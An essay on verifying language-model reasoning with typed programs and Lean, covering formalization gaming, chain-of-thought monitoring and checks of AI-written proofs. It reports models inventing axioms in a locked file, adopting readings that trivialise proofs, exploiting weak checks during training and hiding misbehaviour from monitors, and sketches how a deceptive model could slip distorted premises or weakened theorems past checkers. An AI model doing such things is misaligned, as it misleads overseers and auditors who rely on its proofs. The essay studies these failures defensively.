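Under Perrier's rules for units, a program can add two numbers only if they have the same unit, multiplying by dollars gives dollars, and dividing by dollars is invalid. Mistakes with units can be very expensive. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) cites the $327 million Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost because ground software sent numbers in Imperial units instead of metric ones. Perrier's rules are crude, though, because the ban on dividing by dollars rules out the ordinary way of working out how many $5 tickets $20 will buy.

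A program then matches each line to a rule and checks its inputs. Where simple pattern matching fails, GPT-5 decides which rule applies, so the checker partly relies on the model it is checking. The valid steps go into a typed reasoning graph, which links each operation to the values it uses and the value it returns. In one of Perrier's examples, a bush has 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 loose ones. The graph links 6 and 20 to a multiplication that returns 120, then links 120 and 67 to an addition that returns the answer, 187.

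Four measurements describe the graph, where N is the number of steps and M is the number of operations that the unit rules cover:

```
coverage          = (steps that type-check and enter the graph) / N
evidence validity = (steps whose inputs meet the rule's conditions) / N
unit validity     = (operations with consistent units) / M
path exists       = 1 if typed steps connect the premises to the answer,
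                    otherwise 0
```

The raspberry program scores 1 on all four. A fifth measurement counts the operations on the shortest such path, which here is two. To certify a program, the system applies one of two gates:

| | Relaxed gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence validity | at least 0.30 | at least 0.80 |
| Unit validity | any | at least 0.80 |
| Path from premises to answer | necessary | necessary |
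| Numeric consistency | unnecessary | necessary |

Elsewhere the paper gives a different criterion, coverage of at least 0.50 and evidence validity of at least 0.60, so it is unclear exactly which settings produced the results.

GPT-5 writes three programs for each question. The system discards any that fail the gate and returns the most common answer among the rest. If none passes, it gives no answer.

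### What the scores measure

Perrier tested the system on 199 GSM8K questions and compared it with GPT-5 giving only an answer. Both had three attempts per question. The last two columns show how often individual programs were right when they passed the gate and when they failed it.

| | Questions right | Accepted programs right | Rejected programs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.6% | | |
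| Relaxed gate | 69.8% | 87.2% | 40.9% |
| Strict gate | 54.3% | 91.6% | 42.4% |

The system scored lower with the strict gate because it abstained more often. Only 112 questions had a program that passed the strict gate, and the system must have answered about 108 of those correctly to score 54.3 percent overall. With the relaxed gate, it answered 140 questions and got about 139 right. Either gate would suit a user who prefers no answer to a wrong one.

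The gain over the baseline is much less impressive, because the baseline model wrote no reasoning. *Safe* reports that the older GPT-4o gets 95.0 percent of GSM8K right with ordinary written reasoning. The baseline's 19.6 percent is oddly low even for a model that only gives answers, since Lyu and colleagues measured 46.9 percent for GPT-4 without written reasoning. Perrier mentions that GPT-5's outputs often broke off early, which may have lowered some of the scores. It may also have widened the difference between accepted and rejected programs, because a program that breaks off halfway is likely to fail the gate and also give a wrong answer.

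The gates' own contribution is also hard to work out. Three programs for each of 199 questions make 597, but the figures for individual programs cover 1,200. Of these, accepted and rejected, 63.5 percent were right, which suggests that writing the steps down produced most of the improvement over 19.6 percent, before any gate applied. But Perrier also reports only 35.7 percent accuracy when every program could vote, which is hard to reconcile with the 63.5 percent.

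The relaxed gate can accept a ten-step trace in which seven steps fail their rule's conditions, as long as the valid steps still connect the premises to the answer. The types are also too weak to rule out false arithmetic. Under Curry–Howard a type is a proposition, and ℚ × ℚ → ℚ means only that, given two numbers, there is a number. Both "6 + 7 = 13" and "6 + 7 = 14" fit that type. In Lean the equation itself is the proposition, and "6 + 7 = 14" has no proof. A well-typed program in Perrier's system therefore establishes much less than a Lean theorem, even though both rely on Curry–Howard.

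Perrier normally nudged GPT-5 toward the typed rules. Enforcing them with a rigid grammar instead lowered accuracy from 69.8 percent to 48.9 percent. A developer who required formal reasoning everywhere might see a similar drop, at least with models not trained on the format.

### A wrong program that passes

In another of Perrier's examples, Joseph spent $500 in May and $60 less in June, and GPT-5 had to find his total spending. Its program correctly subtracted 60 from 500 and added the result to 500 to get $940. But it labeled the 60 as a count instead of dollars, so one of its two operations broke the unit rules and the strict gate rejected the program.

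The two programs below, written here for comparison, have no such slip:

```
Program A
may   = 500 usd
cut   = 60 usd
june  = may - cut  = 440 usd
total = may + june = 940 usd

Program B
may   = 500 usd
june  = 60 usd
total = may + june = 560 usd
```

Program B is wrong because it treats the $60 reduction as everything Joseph spent in June. Both programs still pass the strict gate, because they get perfect scores on coverage, evidence, units and path, and their arithmetic is correct. The gate would therefore accept a wrong answer with sensible labels, even though it rejected a right answer because of one bad label. It has to rely on the labels the model supplies. *VerityMath* (2023), which presented an earlier system for checking units in math programs, warned that the units might be inaccurate.

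Finer units would catch some mistakes. In the raspberry problem, `count` covers both clusters and berries, so a program could add 6 clusters to 67 berries without breaking a rule. Separate units would prevent that, but they would not catch the mistake in the Joseph problem, because both of his numbers are dollars. Lean would not reject the sum either, since 500 + 60 = 560 is true and easy to prove. Someone has to compare the program with the question to find the mistake.

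GPT-5 had no incentive to write Program B deliberately, so the difference between 87.2 and 40.9 percent shows only how well the types separate a cooperative model's successes from its accidental errors. A model deliberately understating Joseph's spending could write Program B and satisfy every rule, and the same statistics would not measure how often this happened.

### Proving each step afterwards

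*Safe* checks English reasoning after it is written. The model writes five solutions to a problem, and the system divides them into steps. GPT-4o writes a Lean statement for each step, with the earlier result as the premise and the new one as the conclusion. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model trained to write Lean proofs, then tries up to 16 times to prove each statement.

Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no verification, GPT-4o failed to formalize it, the prover proved it, or the prover failed to prove it. Steps that only repeat or summarize something need no verification. The researchers collected 30,809 Lean statements from solutions to 500 problems, and the prover proved 81.2 percent of them. The prover can fail on a correct step if GPT-4o mistranslated it or if the prover ran out of attempts.

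For this reason *Safe* does not reject a solution because of one unproved step. A small neural network takes the sequence of states as input and scores the solution. The system combines this score with one from a reward model, a language model trained to predict whether steps are likely to lead to a correct answer. It then picks the solution with the best combined score out of the five. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

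| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 49.1 | 76.9 |
| Majority vote among five | 50.5 | 78.9 |
| Choice by Lean states alone | 55.1 | 78.9 |
| Choice by the best reward model alone | 58.1 | 79.8 |
| Choice by *Safe* | 60.0 | 80.4 |
| At least one of the five correct | 70.8 | 87.8 |

The combination beat the best reward model by 1.9 points for Llama 3.1 and by 0.6 for GPT-4o. It needed roughly four to eight times as many model queries as a reward model.

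The individual proofs protect against deceptive argument better than the score does. A proved step follows from its stated premise, whereas a reward model gives only an estimate. But the scoring network's only input is which of the four states each step is in, and the researchers concede that its output has a fairly indirect relation to Lean's results. A reader who wants the benefit of the proofs has to read them, along with GPT-4o's translations. *Safe* does not protect against steganography, because the English solution keeps its original wording, including every step that needed no verification.

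*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent the kind of misreading in Program B. A model extracts the facts and constraints from the question without seeing the reasoning, so it cannot adjust them to fit a mistake. A separate call to the model translates the reasoning into a small formal language. A program then recomputes the arithmetic and checks that each step relies only on the extracted facts, stated assumptions or earlier steps. A language model judges the steps that are not calculations. If any check fails, the reasoning model gets an error report and tries again, for up to five rounds.

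The method raised the accuracy of a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 83.3 to 90.0 percent, a gain of two problems out of 30. In a robot-planning task, where the program could check positions and obstacles, success rose from 60.3 to 89.3 percent. On stories about family relationships, which involve almost no calculation, the method scored 70.0 percent and did no better than a simpler method that had the model question its own draft. Extracting the facts separately helped with planning but slightly reduced accuracy on the family stories.

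For Joseph's spending, the extracted facts should include that he spent $60 less in June than in May, which would conflict with Program B's claim that he spent $60 in June. But a language model would have to notice the conflict, because *VeryTrace* relies on one for tasks such as checking claims against the facts. The error reports could also help a dishonest model learn which misreadings go undetected. Zhong and colleagues did not test for this, since they were trying to correct mistakes.

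### Whether the model reasoned that way

As evidence that typed programs reflect the model's reasoning, Perrier compares them with chains of thought in English. In 43 percent of cases every operation in the program matched a line of the English text, in 38 percent at least half but not all did, and in 19 percent fewer than half did. Perrier takes the high rates of agreement as a sign that the programs are more than rationalizations after the fact. However, neither text is a record of the model's computation, so a model that invented the same justification twice would also produce a perfect match.

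Changing the trace is a better test. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a hint into a model's reasoning to see whether its answers change. If they do not, the model may not be relying on that reasoning. For Program A, a researcher could replace June's 440 with 450 and let GPT-5 finish. An answer of $950 would suggest that the model used the written value, and $940 that it got the total from somewhere else. Perrier reports no such test. With Lyu and colleagues' method, the answer would certainly reflect the change, because Python calculates it from the written numbers. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) likewise regards structured traces as more informative when the answer is forced to depend on them.

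A well-typed trace is good evidence that the answer has a derivation that obeys the type rules. It is weak evidence that GPT-5 used that derivation, because the model can reason privately before it writes the program. Running the program shows how it produces the answer, but not why the model chose that program.

For that, researchers probably have to examine the model's internal computation. Zhao and colleagues, in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, found patterns inside a model that predicted errors in its reasoning, and corrected some errors by altering individual internal features. The patterns differed between kinds of reasoning tasks, so a detector built for arithmetic might not work on other tasks.

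## Logic problems translated into Lean and whether models bend the premises

Program B's premises were wrong. GPT-5 had no reason to get them wrong, but a model told to prove something has a reason to alter a premise, because a small change can make an impossible proof easy. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models do this when they write both the premises and the proof in Lean.

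The test used 303 logic problems in English and two models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of the problems, 203 came from the FOLIO collection, where each problem gives a few premises and a conclusion that is true, false or uncertain given those premises. The other 100 came from Multi-LogiEval, whose yes-or-no questions take three to five steps to answer. Each model attempted every problem three times under each set of conditions.

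### Every premise is an axiom

The model turns each premise into an axiom and the conclusion into a theorem. It then tries to prove the theorem or its negation. One example in the researchers' prompt states that the cat is blue and that anyone blue is nice, and asks whether the cat is nice:

```lean
axiom obj : Type
axiom Cat : obj
axiom Blue : obj → Prop
axiom Nice : obj → Prop
axiom T1 : Blue Cat
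axiom R1 : ∀ x : obj, Blue x → Nice x

theorem cat_nice : Nice Cat := R1 Cat T1
```

The first four lines introduce a kind of object, a cat and two properties. `T1` and `R1` are the premises, and the proof applies the rule `R1` to the cat. A model that proves the theorem answers True, one that proves the negation answers False, and one that can prove neither answers Uncertain. If Lean rejected the code, the model saw the error messages and could try again, up to three times.

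Nothing in this file defines "blue" or "nice". A mathematician working in Lean takes most terms from a library, whose definitions limit how far a translation can depart from the original meaning. The list of axioms is also more useful in mathematics. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) counts a theorem as finished only if `#print axioms` returns just Lean's three standard axioms, so an invented axiom is easy to spot even if its name is plausible. In the logic problems every premise is an axiom, so an invented one would appear in the list alongside the real ones.

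### Kinds of unfaithful formalization

Kim and colleagues classified formalization errors. They started from earlier research on single sentences, including a study of 604,000 faulty student translations, and added errors that arise only when formalizing a whole set of premises.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | The axiom has the wrong property, object, quantifier, negation, connective, scope, direction or order | "Ann likes Bob" becomes "Bob likes Ann" |
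| Fabrication | An axiom has no source in the text, and may even be the conclusion itself | "The cat is nice" becomes an axiom |
| Omission | A premise is missing, or has lost its condition | "Anyone blue is nice" becomes "everyone is nice" |
| Contradiction | The axioms conflict | The cat is blue and is not blue |

Contradictions are useful to a cheat because any statement at all follows from them.

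Many of these errors hurt the model's own proof. Reversing `R1` to say that anyone nice is blue, for example, would make the proof about the cat fail. Kim and colleagues therefore count an error as gaming only if the proof would have failed without it. This definition depends on the outcome rather than intent, which suits an auditor, who can compare the code with the text but can't observe a motive. The definition also includes innocent slips that happen to help and excludes deliberate distortions that don't.

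### Three kinds of pressure and a soft lock

In the baseline condition, the model chose its own answer, and the prompt included an example of each possible answer. In the directed condition, the model was given each problem twice and told to prove the conclusion true one time and false the other. It could report failure, and an example showed how. The nudged condition removed that example and added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The researchers took the idea from an experiment in which reasoning models tampered with a chess game after being told to beat a chess engine.

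In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. In a second call, it received this file and the original English, with instructions to supply the proof and change nothing else. Only this instruction protected the file, which they call locked. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) describes a mechanical lock, in which a program cuts the proof out of the model's answer and attaches it to the original statement, discarding any change to the premises. Instructions alone were known to be unreliable, since models tested on the algebra problems in *FATE* (2025) sometimes altered the given statement although they were told not to.

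The researchers looked for three signs of trouble: compiled code that gave a wrong answer of True or False, successful proofs for opposite answers to the same problem, and any change to the locked file. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged the suspicious cases using the taxonomy. When the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, they found six errors it had missed and some false alarms over wording that was logically equivalent. None of the three checks detects a misreading that leads to the right answer and stays the same from one stage to the next.

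### Mostly honest failures in a single pass

When the models wrote everything in one pass, they seldom forced a proof. In the baseline condition, 94 to 98 percent of their True and False answers were right. About 64 percent of the FOLIO conclusions are not true, so a model told to prove them all true should fail about that often if it doesn't force proofs. GPT-5 failed 66 percent of the time, and 62 percent with the nudge. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) also found that models are generally good at noticing when the axioms are insufficient to support a conclusion. Some reported failures may still be sandbagging.

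The judge examined 124 wrong answers from the single-pass conditions and found that 95 of them, or 77 percent, rested on faithful formalizations. If the axioms are faithful and the kernel accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the premises. When such an answer is still marked wrong, the model's answer did not match its proof, the problem is faulty or ambiguous, or the judge overlooked a mistranslation.

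Both happen. One FOLIO problem places Beijing in northern China and asks whether it is in southern China, and the official answer is Uncertain. In another set of problems, James works in the lab according to one premise and does not according to the next. The 77 percent therefore partly measures bad questions, and it would be lower if the judge had caught every error. Kim and colleagues also count 290 wrong answers in these conditions across all three runs, and they do not explain how they arrived at the 124.

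The nudge had some effect. Among the wrong answers, 17 of 49 in the nudged condition had unfaithful formalizations, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions. The most common fault, in 11 of the 29 unfaithful cases, was an axiom that stated common knowledge that was not in the text. Only two models included the conclusion as an axiom in their files.

Proofs of opposite answers were also rare, and most of them on FOLIO came from the faulty problems. After the researchers removed those, only four FOLIO problems still had proofs of opposite answers, all from GPT-5 with the nudge. On Multi-LogiEval, they attributed 33 of the proofs to faults or ambiguities in the questions and 27 to unfaithful formalization. One ambiguous question is "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" It can be read as whether sunburn implies sun or as whether Alex was burnt and it was sunny, and the answers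 differ.

### Axioms added to the locked file

The two-stage experiment was meant to keep the premises safe from the prover, but it produced more wrong answers. These are the results on FOLIO, with the wrong answers added up over three runs:

| | Answered Uncertain | True or False answers that were right | Wrong True or False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one pass | 43.1% | 93.8% | 21 |
| GPT-5, two stages | 26.9% | 70.5% | 111 |
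| DeepSeek-R1, one pass | 42.9% | 93.9% | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1, two stages | 36.7% | 78.2% | 72 |

Across both sets of problems, GPT-5 added axioms to the locked file in 107 of 909 attempts. The researchers set aside two of these because the problems were faulty, and had the judge classify the other 105. In 59, GPT-5 had made the conclusion an axiom. In 17 it had added common knowledge, in 13 something with no basis, and in 12 an axiom that contradicted the others. The judge considered only two of the additions faithful.

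GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly when it was stuck. It did so on 88 problems, but on 73 of them only in some runs. On those 73, the runs with an added axiom averaged 2.06 attempts at the second stage, compared with 1.31 for the other runs.

The set-up probably encouraged the unfaithfulness. The second prompt allowed the answer Uncertain, but its only example showed a successful proof, and the model could not correct a bad formalization from the first stage. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may have induced some of it. The pressure is still realistic, because a developer may well give one system a specification and ask another to prove it, and invented axioms have also appeared in software verification.

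DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms only twice, yet it gave 111 wrong answers across both sets of problems in the two-stage experiment. Except where the question itself was faulty, the trouble must have begun in the first stage. Some of the trouble was inconsistent translation. The researchers found the same sentence, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts", translated as a claim about some person in one run and about every person in another. They don't report how often DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated a premise without the judge noticing, and the evidence that it did so to make a proof easier comes from individual cases.

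### Medals in Tokyo and designs by Max

Case 177 includes the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games, and the official answer is True. With the declarations left out, and with the short proofs and the name `added` filled in for illustration, the two models' files came down to this:

```lean
-- DeepSeek-R1
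axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic := usMedals

-- GPT-5
axiom P3 : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
axiom added : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics
theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics := added
```

GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, as a claim about a place, but the conclusion is about an event. Deriving the conclusion requires a rule that whoever won the most medals in a place also won the most at the games held there, which the text never states. GPT-5 added the conclusion itself as an axiom instead of this rule. It then answered Uncertain, apparently because it had identified the axiom as illegitimate. Comparing the stages revealed the change.

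DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the event, which made it the same statement as the conclusion. It wrote in its chain of thought that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway. Its answer, True, was marked correct, and the judge found nothing wrong.

Most people would take "won the most medals in Tokyo" to mean at the Tokyo games, and DeepSeek-R1 may have used that meaning because it is the natural one, which makes the case less damning than it first looks. But its file leaves out the rule needed for this step, and the rule is not true in general, because Tokyo also hosted the summer games in 1964. If the file had stated the rule, a reader could have objected to it.

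In Case 41, the conclusion mentions "a design by Max", meaning one that Max created. DeepSeek-R1, working in a single pass, formalized this with a property called `Adores`. In its chain of thought, it wrote that the phrase was "interpreted as referring to designs adored by Max". It also concluded there that the answer was Uncertain, but it answered True. The correct answer was False. The judge missed this substitution too, although a careful reader with the question could have spotted it from the property's name.

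### What the Lean file leaves out

A Lean file shows which reading a model used, but in both cases DeepSeek-R1's English reasoning revealed facts that no check of the Lean files would have shown. It showed that the model had consciously adopted the reading. In Case 177 it also showed that the model knew how the reading would affect the proof, and in Case 41 that the final answer contradicted the model's own conclusion.

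*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a similar example from a small Qwen model. The model had to formalize a claim about polynomials of any degree but did so only for degree 5. It wrote in its chain of thought that this "significantly distorts the original statement", and a monitor that read this rejected the formalization. Training had rewarded the model for reasoning that was informative about its output, which may explain why it disclosed the change. In another example from the same experiments, the monitor missed a formalization that was too specific.

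A developer who replaced English reasoning with Lean would lose this evidence, but could keep it by requiring a Lean proof in addition to the English. The developer could then also compare the proof with the English reasoning, which is useful because *FATE* includes formal proofs that do not match the models' earlier reasoning.

An admission such as DeepSeek-R1's is strong evidence, but a chain of thought without one proves little. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined how a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 came to agree with users who were wrong. In 6 percent of the sentences that tipped it toward the wrong answer, the model acknowledged that the answer fitted poorly and forced it to fit anyway, while 41 percent of the sentences were plausible but false rationalizations. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), models also justified siding with a user by arguing only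 one side of a question.

Training can make admissions even rarer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites experiments in which penalizing bad reasoning did not stop the misbehavior but made the chain of thought look harmless. In others, models learned to keep misbehavior out of their chain of thought just from training on documents that described a monitor.

The comparison between the two models is also incomplete. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought is public, but OpenAI releases only summaries for its reasoning models, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). GPT-5 may have considered the same convenient readings without outsiders knowing.

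The defense against steganography conflicts with the defense against mistranslation. Renaming everything in a proof erases any message hidden in the names, but in the logic problems the name is the only link between a property and its meaning. If a program had changed `Adores` to `P7`, even a careful reader could not have told that DeepSeek-R1 had swapped one idea for another. A developer could avoid this by setting the list of names and their meanings before the model starts, but somebody would then have to do part of the translation for every problem.

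### Deceptive argument with a valid proof

If Lean checks every step of a deceptive argument, the deception must be in the premises or the statement being proved, and the taxonomy shows what forms it could take. With the lease that requires two months' notice, a model arguing deceptively that the tenant may leave tomorrow could make that conclusion an axiom, which anyone who compared the file with the lease would see. It could drop the condition about notice, an omission that is easier to miss in a long contract. It could add an axiom that a text message counts as notice, which sounds reasonable but may not be legally correct. Or it could apply a property called `GaveNotice` to tenants who had only mentioned that they might move. Lean's kernel would accept a valid proof based on any of these.

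*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) observes that people leave premises unstated either because they seem obvious or because the speaker would rather not have them examined. Lean still prevents a deceiver from relying on unstated premises, because a proof can use only what has been written down. A reader can therefore compare the whole list of premises with its source.

The comparison can still be hard. For *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) went through 400 examples from real confidentiality agreements, each pairing a contract clause with a claim about it. In 71 cases the claim was originally labeled as following from the clause, but the researchers found that it followed only with an unstated assumption. For example, one clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". It does not strictly follow that spoken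 information is covered, because no premise establishes that speech is a form of disclosure. Two annotators trained in formal reasoning disagreed on 19 percent of the labels, mostly about whether a clause supported a claim or fell short. A reviewer who rejects every added assumption will reject a good deal of sound legal reasoning, but accepting reasonable assumptions gives a dishonest model a chance to pass off unjustified ones as reasonable.

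Automatic checks help with some of these problems. A mechanical lock would have stopped all of GPT-5's additions in the second stage, and a program could search each set of axioms for contradictions. Neither check would have changed how DeepSeek-R1 read the medals premise.

For that kind of error, *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a round trip. A model formalizes a sentence, translates the result back into English and formalizes it again, and a program tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. A consistent misreading could pass this test. In Case 177, the two versions would probably be equivalent, because formalizing "The United States won the most medals in the last Olympics" would produce the same axiom that DeepSeek-R1 wrote.

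Comparing the English versions would be more likely to expose the change from Tokyo to the last Olympics. But round trips do not always beat simpler methods. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a test on Lean statements in which a round trip scored 0.65 and a simpler method scored 0.85, where 1 is perfect. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) takes another approach, linking each part of the English to the matching part of the Lean and evaluating each link separately. This would point a reviewer to the link between "Tokyo" and `lastOlympic`.

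None of this shows that GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 was trying to deceive anyone. They had no audience to mislead, and in Case 177 GPT-5 declined to claim what its added axiom "proved". The same errors can arise when a system is only trying to get code to compile. The tutoring system in *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged about 2 percent of its translations of correct steps unfaithful, but 22 of 117 (19 percent) of its translations of incorrect steps. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, that prevented the Lean statement from compiling. The system revised the statement until it compiled, which corrected the slip, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

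### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Kim and colleagues' experiment with newer models. The closest test is *FaithformBench*, which took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and altered each one to make it invalid. A faithful translation of an altered step should be false. Four small models specialized in translating mathematics into Lean often produced a provable statement instead, and the model that did best on correct steps generally made this error most often.

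One model, Kimina, received a false claim with the premise that 3ˣ = 5. It declared x a whole number, although it had treated x as a real number in the correct version of the same step. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premises became contradictory and the false claim followed from them. The researchers think this behavior comes from training that rewards correct Lean proofs. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did this much less often.

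Training can also produce outright cheating. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a Lean prover that learned to exploit weak checks during reinforcement learning. The checks let it edit the material surrounding a theorem, and stricter ones suppressed the cheating. Kim and colleagues pressured their models only through prompts, so their mild results may not hold for a model trained with a reward for every proof that compiled.

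Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how much of the problem comes from feedback by having models translate 227 statements from university textbooks without proving them. Giving GPT-5.2 Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but the share that also passed a check of their meaning rose by only 27. Nearly half of the gain in compiling translations was therefore valid Lean that the judges did not accept as faithful.

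More recent models did far better without any feedback. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled 94 and 96 percent of the time. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of these, but a closer review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real translation errors in only four. The reviewers did not examine the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, honest mistakes in translation seem to be getting rare.

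This makes deliberate ones harder to find by looking for errors. Let e be the share of translations that are unfaithful, m the share of those that a judge misses, and f the share of faithful translations that it wrongly rejects. Then:

```
share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)
```

With m and f both at 10 percent, 79 percent of the judge's rejections are correct if 30 percent of the translations are unfaithful, but only 8 percent are correct if 1 percent are unfaithful. An auditor checking a strong model's work for occasional distorted premises would spend most of the time on false alarms, and the judge would still miss one distorted premise in ten.

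## What was proved in OpenAI's Lean files and in a cryptographic library

Each premise in the logic problems was about a sentence long, so a careful reader could compare the premises with the Lean file in minutes. By late 2026, AI systems were writing formal proofs too long for anyone to read, about open problems in mathematics and about software in daily use. In both areas, a proof could pass the checker and still establish less than people assumed.

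On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it was also sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more as it obtained them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". Within two days, Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first such issues, in three manuscripts that had no Lean code. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reported that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by October 10, which they called normal for frontier mathematics. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

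### Buzzard's questions

Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formalization at Imperial College London, discussed that gap in a November post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He proposes four questions about a Lean repository, particularly one written by AI: whether its statement matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Nobody had yet answered all four for many of OpenAI's papers, though he had no reason to expect bad answers.

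Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same shortcoming.

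OpenAI published Lean files alongside the papers but never said that the files covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that some formalizations were unfinished on the day of the release. So this was not a deception, but a reader who assumed that the Lean file next to a paper proved its main result would have been wrong about one time in eight.

Stricter checking of the proof would not have helped that reader. The Lean statement for paper 194 is in a folder of challenge files for `comparator`, the tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement. The challenge file states only the corollary, so `comparator` would approve a valid proof of it, and somebody would still have to notice that the paper claims more.

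### A false Fermat and a weak one

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard offers a Lean version that compiles. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers ℕ include 0 and the equation holds when a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3. Lean still compiles the definition because it only has to be well-formed. A proof of the statement would not compile, so anyone who tried to prove the theorem would find the mistake.

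A mistake in the other direction would not. Suppose that the author fixes the problem with zero but adds one condition too many:

```lean
def WeakFermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → 4 ∣ n →
    ∀ a b c : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The condition `4 ∣ n` restricts the claim to exponents divisible by 4. That version is true and follows from an argument Fermat wrote down for fourth powers in the 17th century. Lean would accept the proof with only the standard axioms, and the file could still carry the name of the famous theorem. Weakening a statement makes it easier to prove, so a model could use this kind of error to get credit for a theorem it has not proved. Making the statement too strong would not help the model, and the difficulty of proving it would reveal the error.

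### Statements that run to thousands of lines

Anyone who knows Lean can spot both mistakes in the statement of Fermat's theorem because it takes two lines and uses only basic arithmetic. Most research mathematics uses concepts that Lean's main library, Mathlib, does not define yet, so a formal statement has to include its own definitions. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. That code contained no proof and was needed only to state the conjecture.

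The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case because it does have a proof. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. Most of these building blocks fall into regular families, and the 26 exceptions are called sporadic groups. The original proof takes up tens of thousands of pages, and the startup Axiom Math announced a complete Lean version in November 2026. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of a library called Tau Ceti, for which people set the roadmap and AI systems write and review the code. About 5,600 of those lines affect the theorem's meaning because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups.

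Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This argument is reasonable, though it sounds circular. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a wrong definition had replaced a sporadic group with some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and the proof should have failed.

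The argument protects against only some mistakes. If the definitions included an extra group on the list, or defined "simple" so strictly that some groups no longer counted, the theorem would be weaker but still provable. Honest errors presumably strengthen the theorem in some places and weaken it in others, so a successful proof of a long and demanding statement is decent evidence that the definitions are sound. It is much weaker evidence when whoever wrote the definitions wants the proof to succeed.

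None of this suggests that Axiom's statement is wrong. In November, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, reported that outside experts had told the magazine they were satisfied with the company's formalizations. The column also reported that Meta's effort in May to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors, so the quality of AI formalizations had improved a great deal within half a year.

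### Compiling 13 million lines

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, which can be hard to check. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and asked Buzzard to look at the result. Agents had worked on it for 11 days and written 13 million lines. He tried to compile the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code can in theory delete files on the machine that compiles it, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

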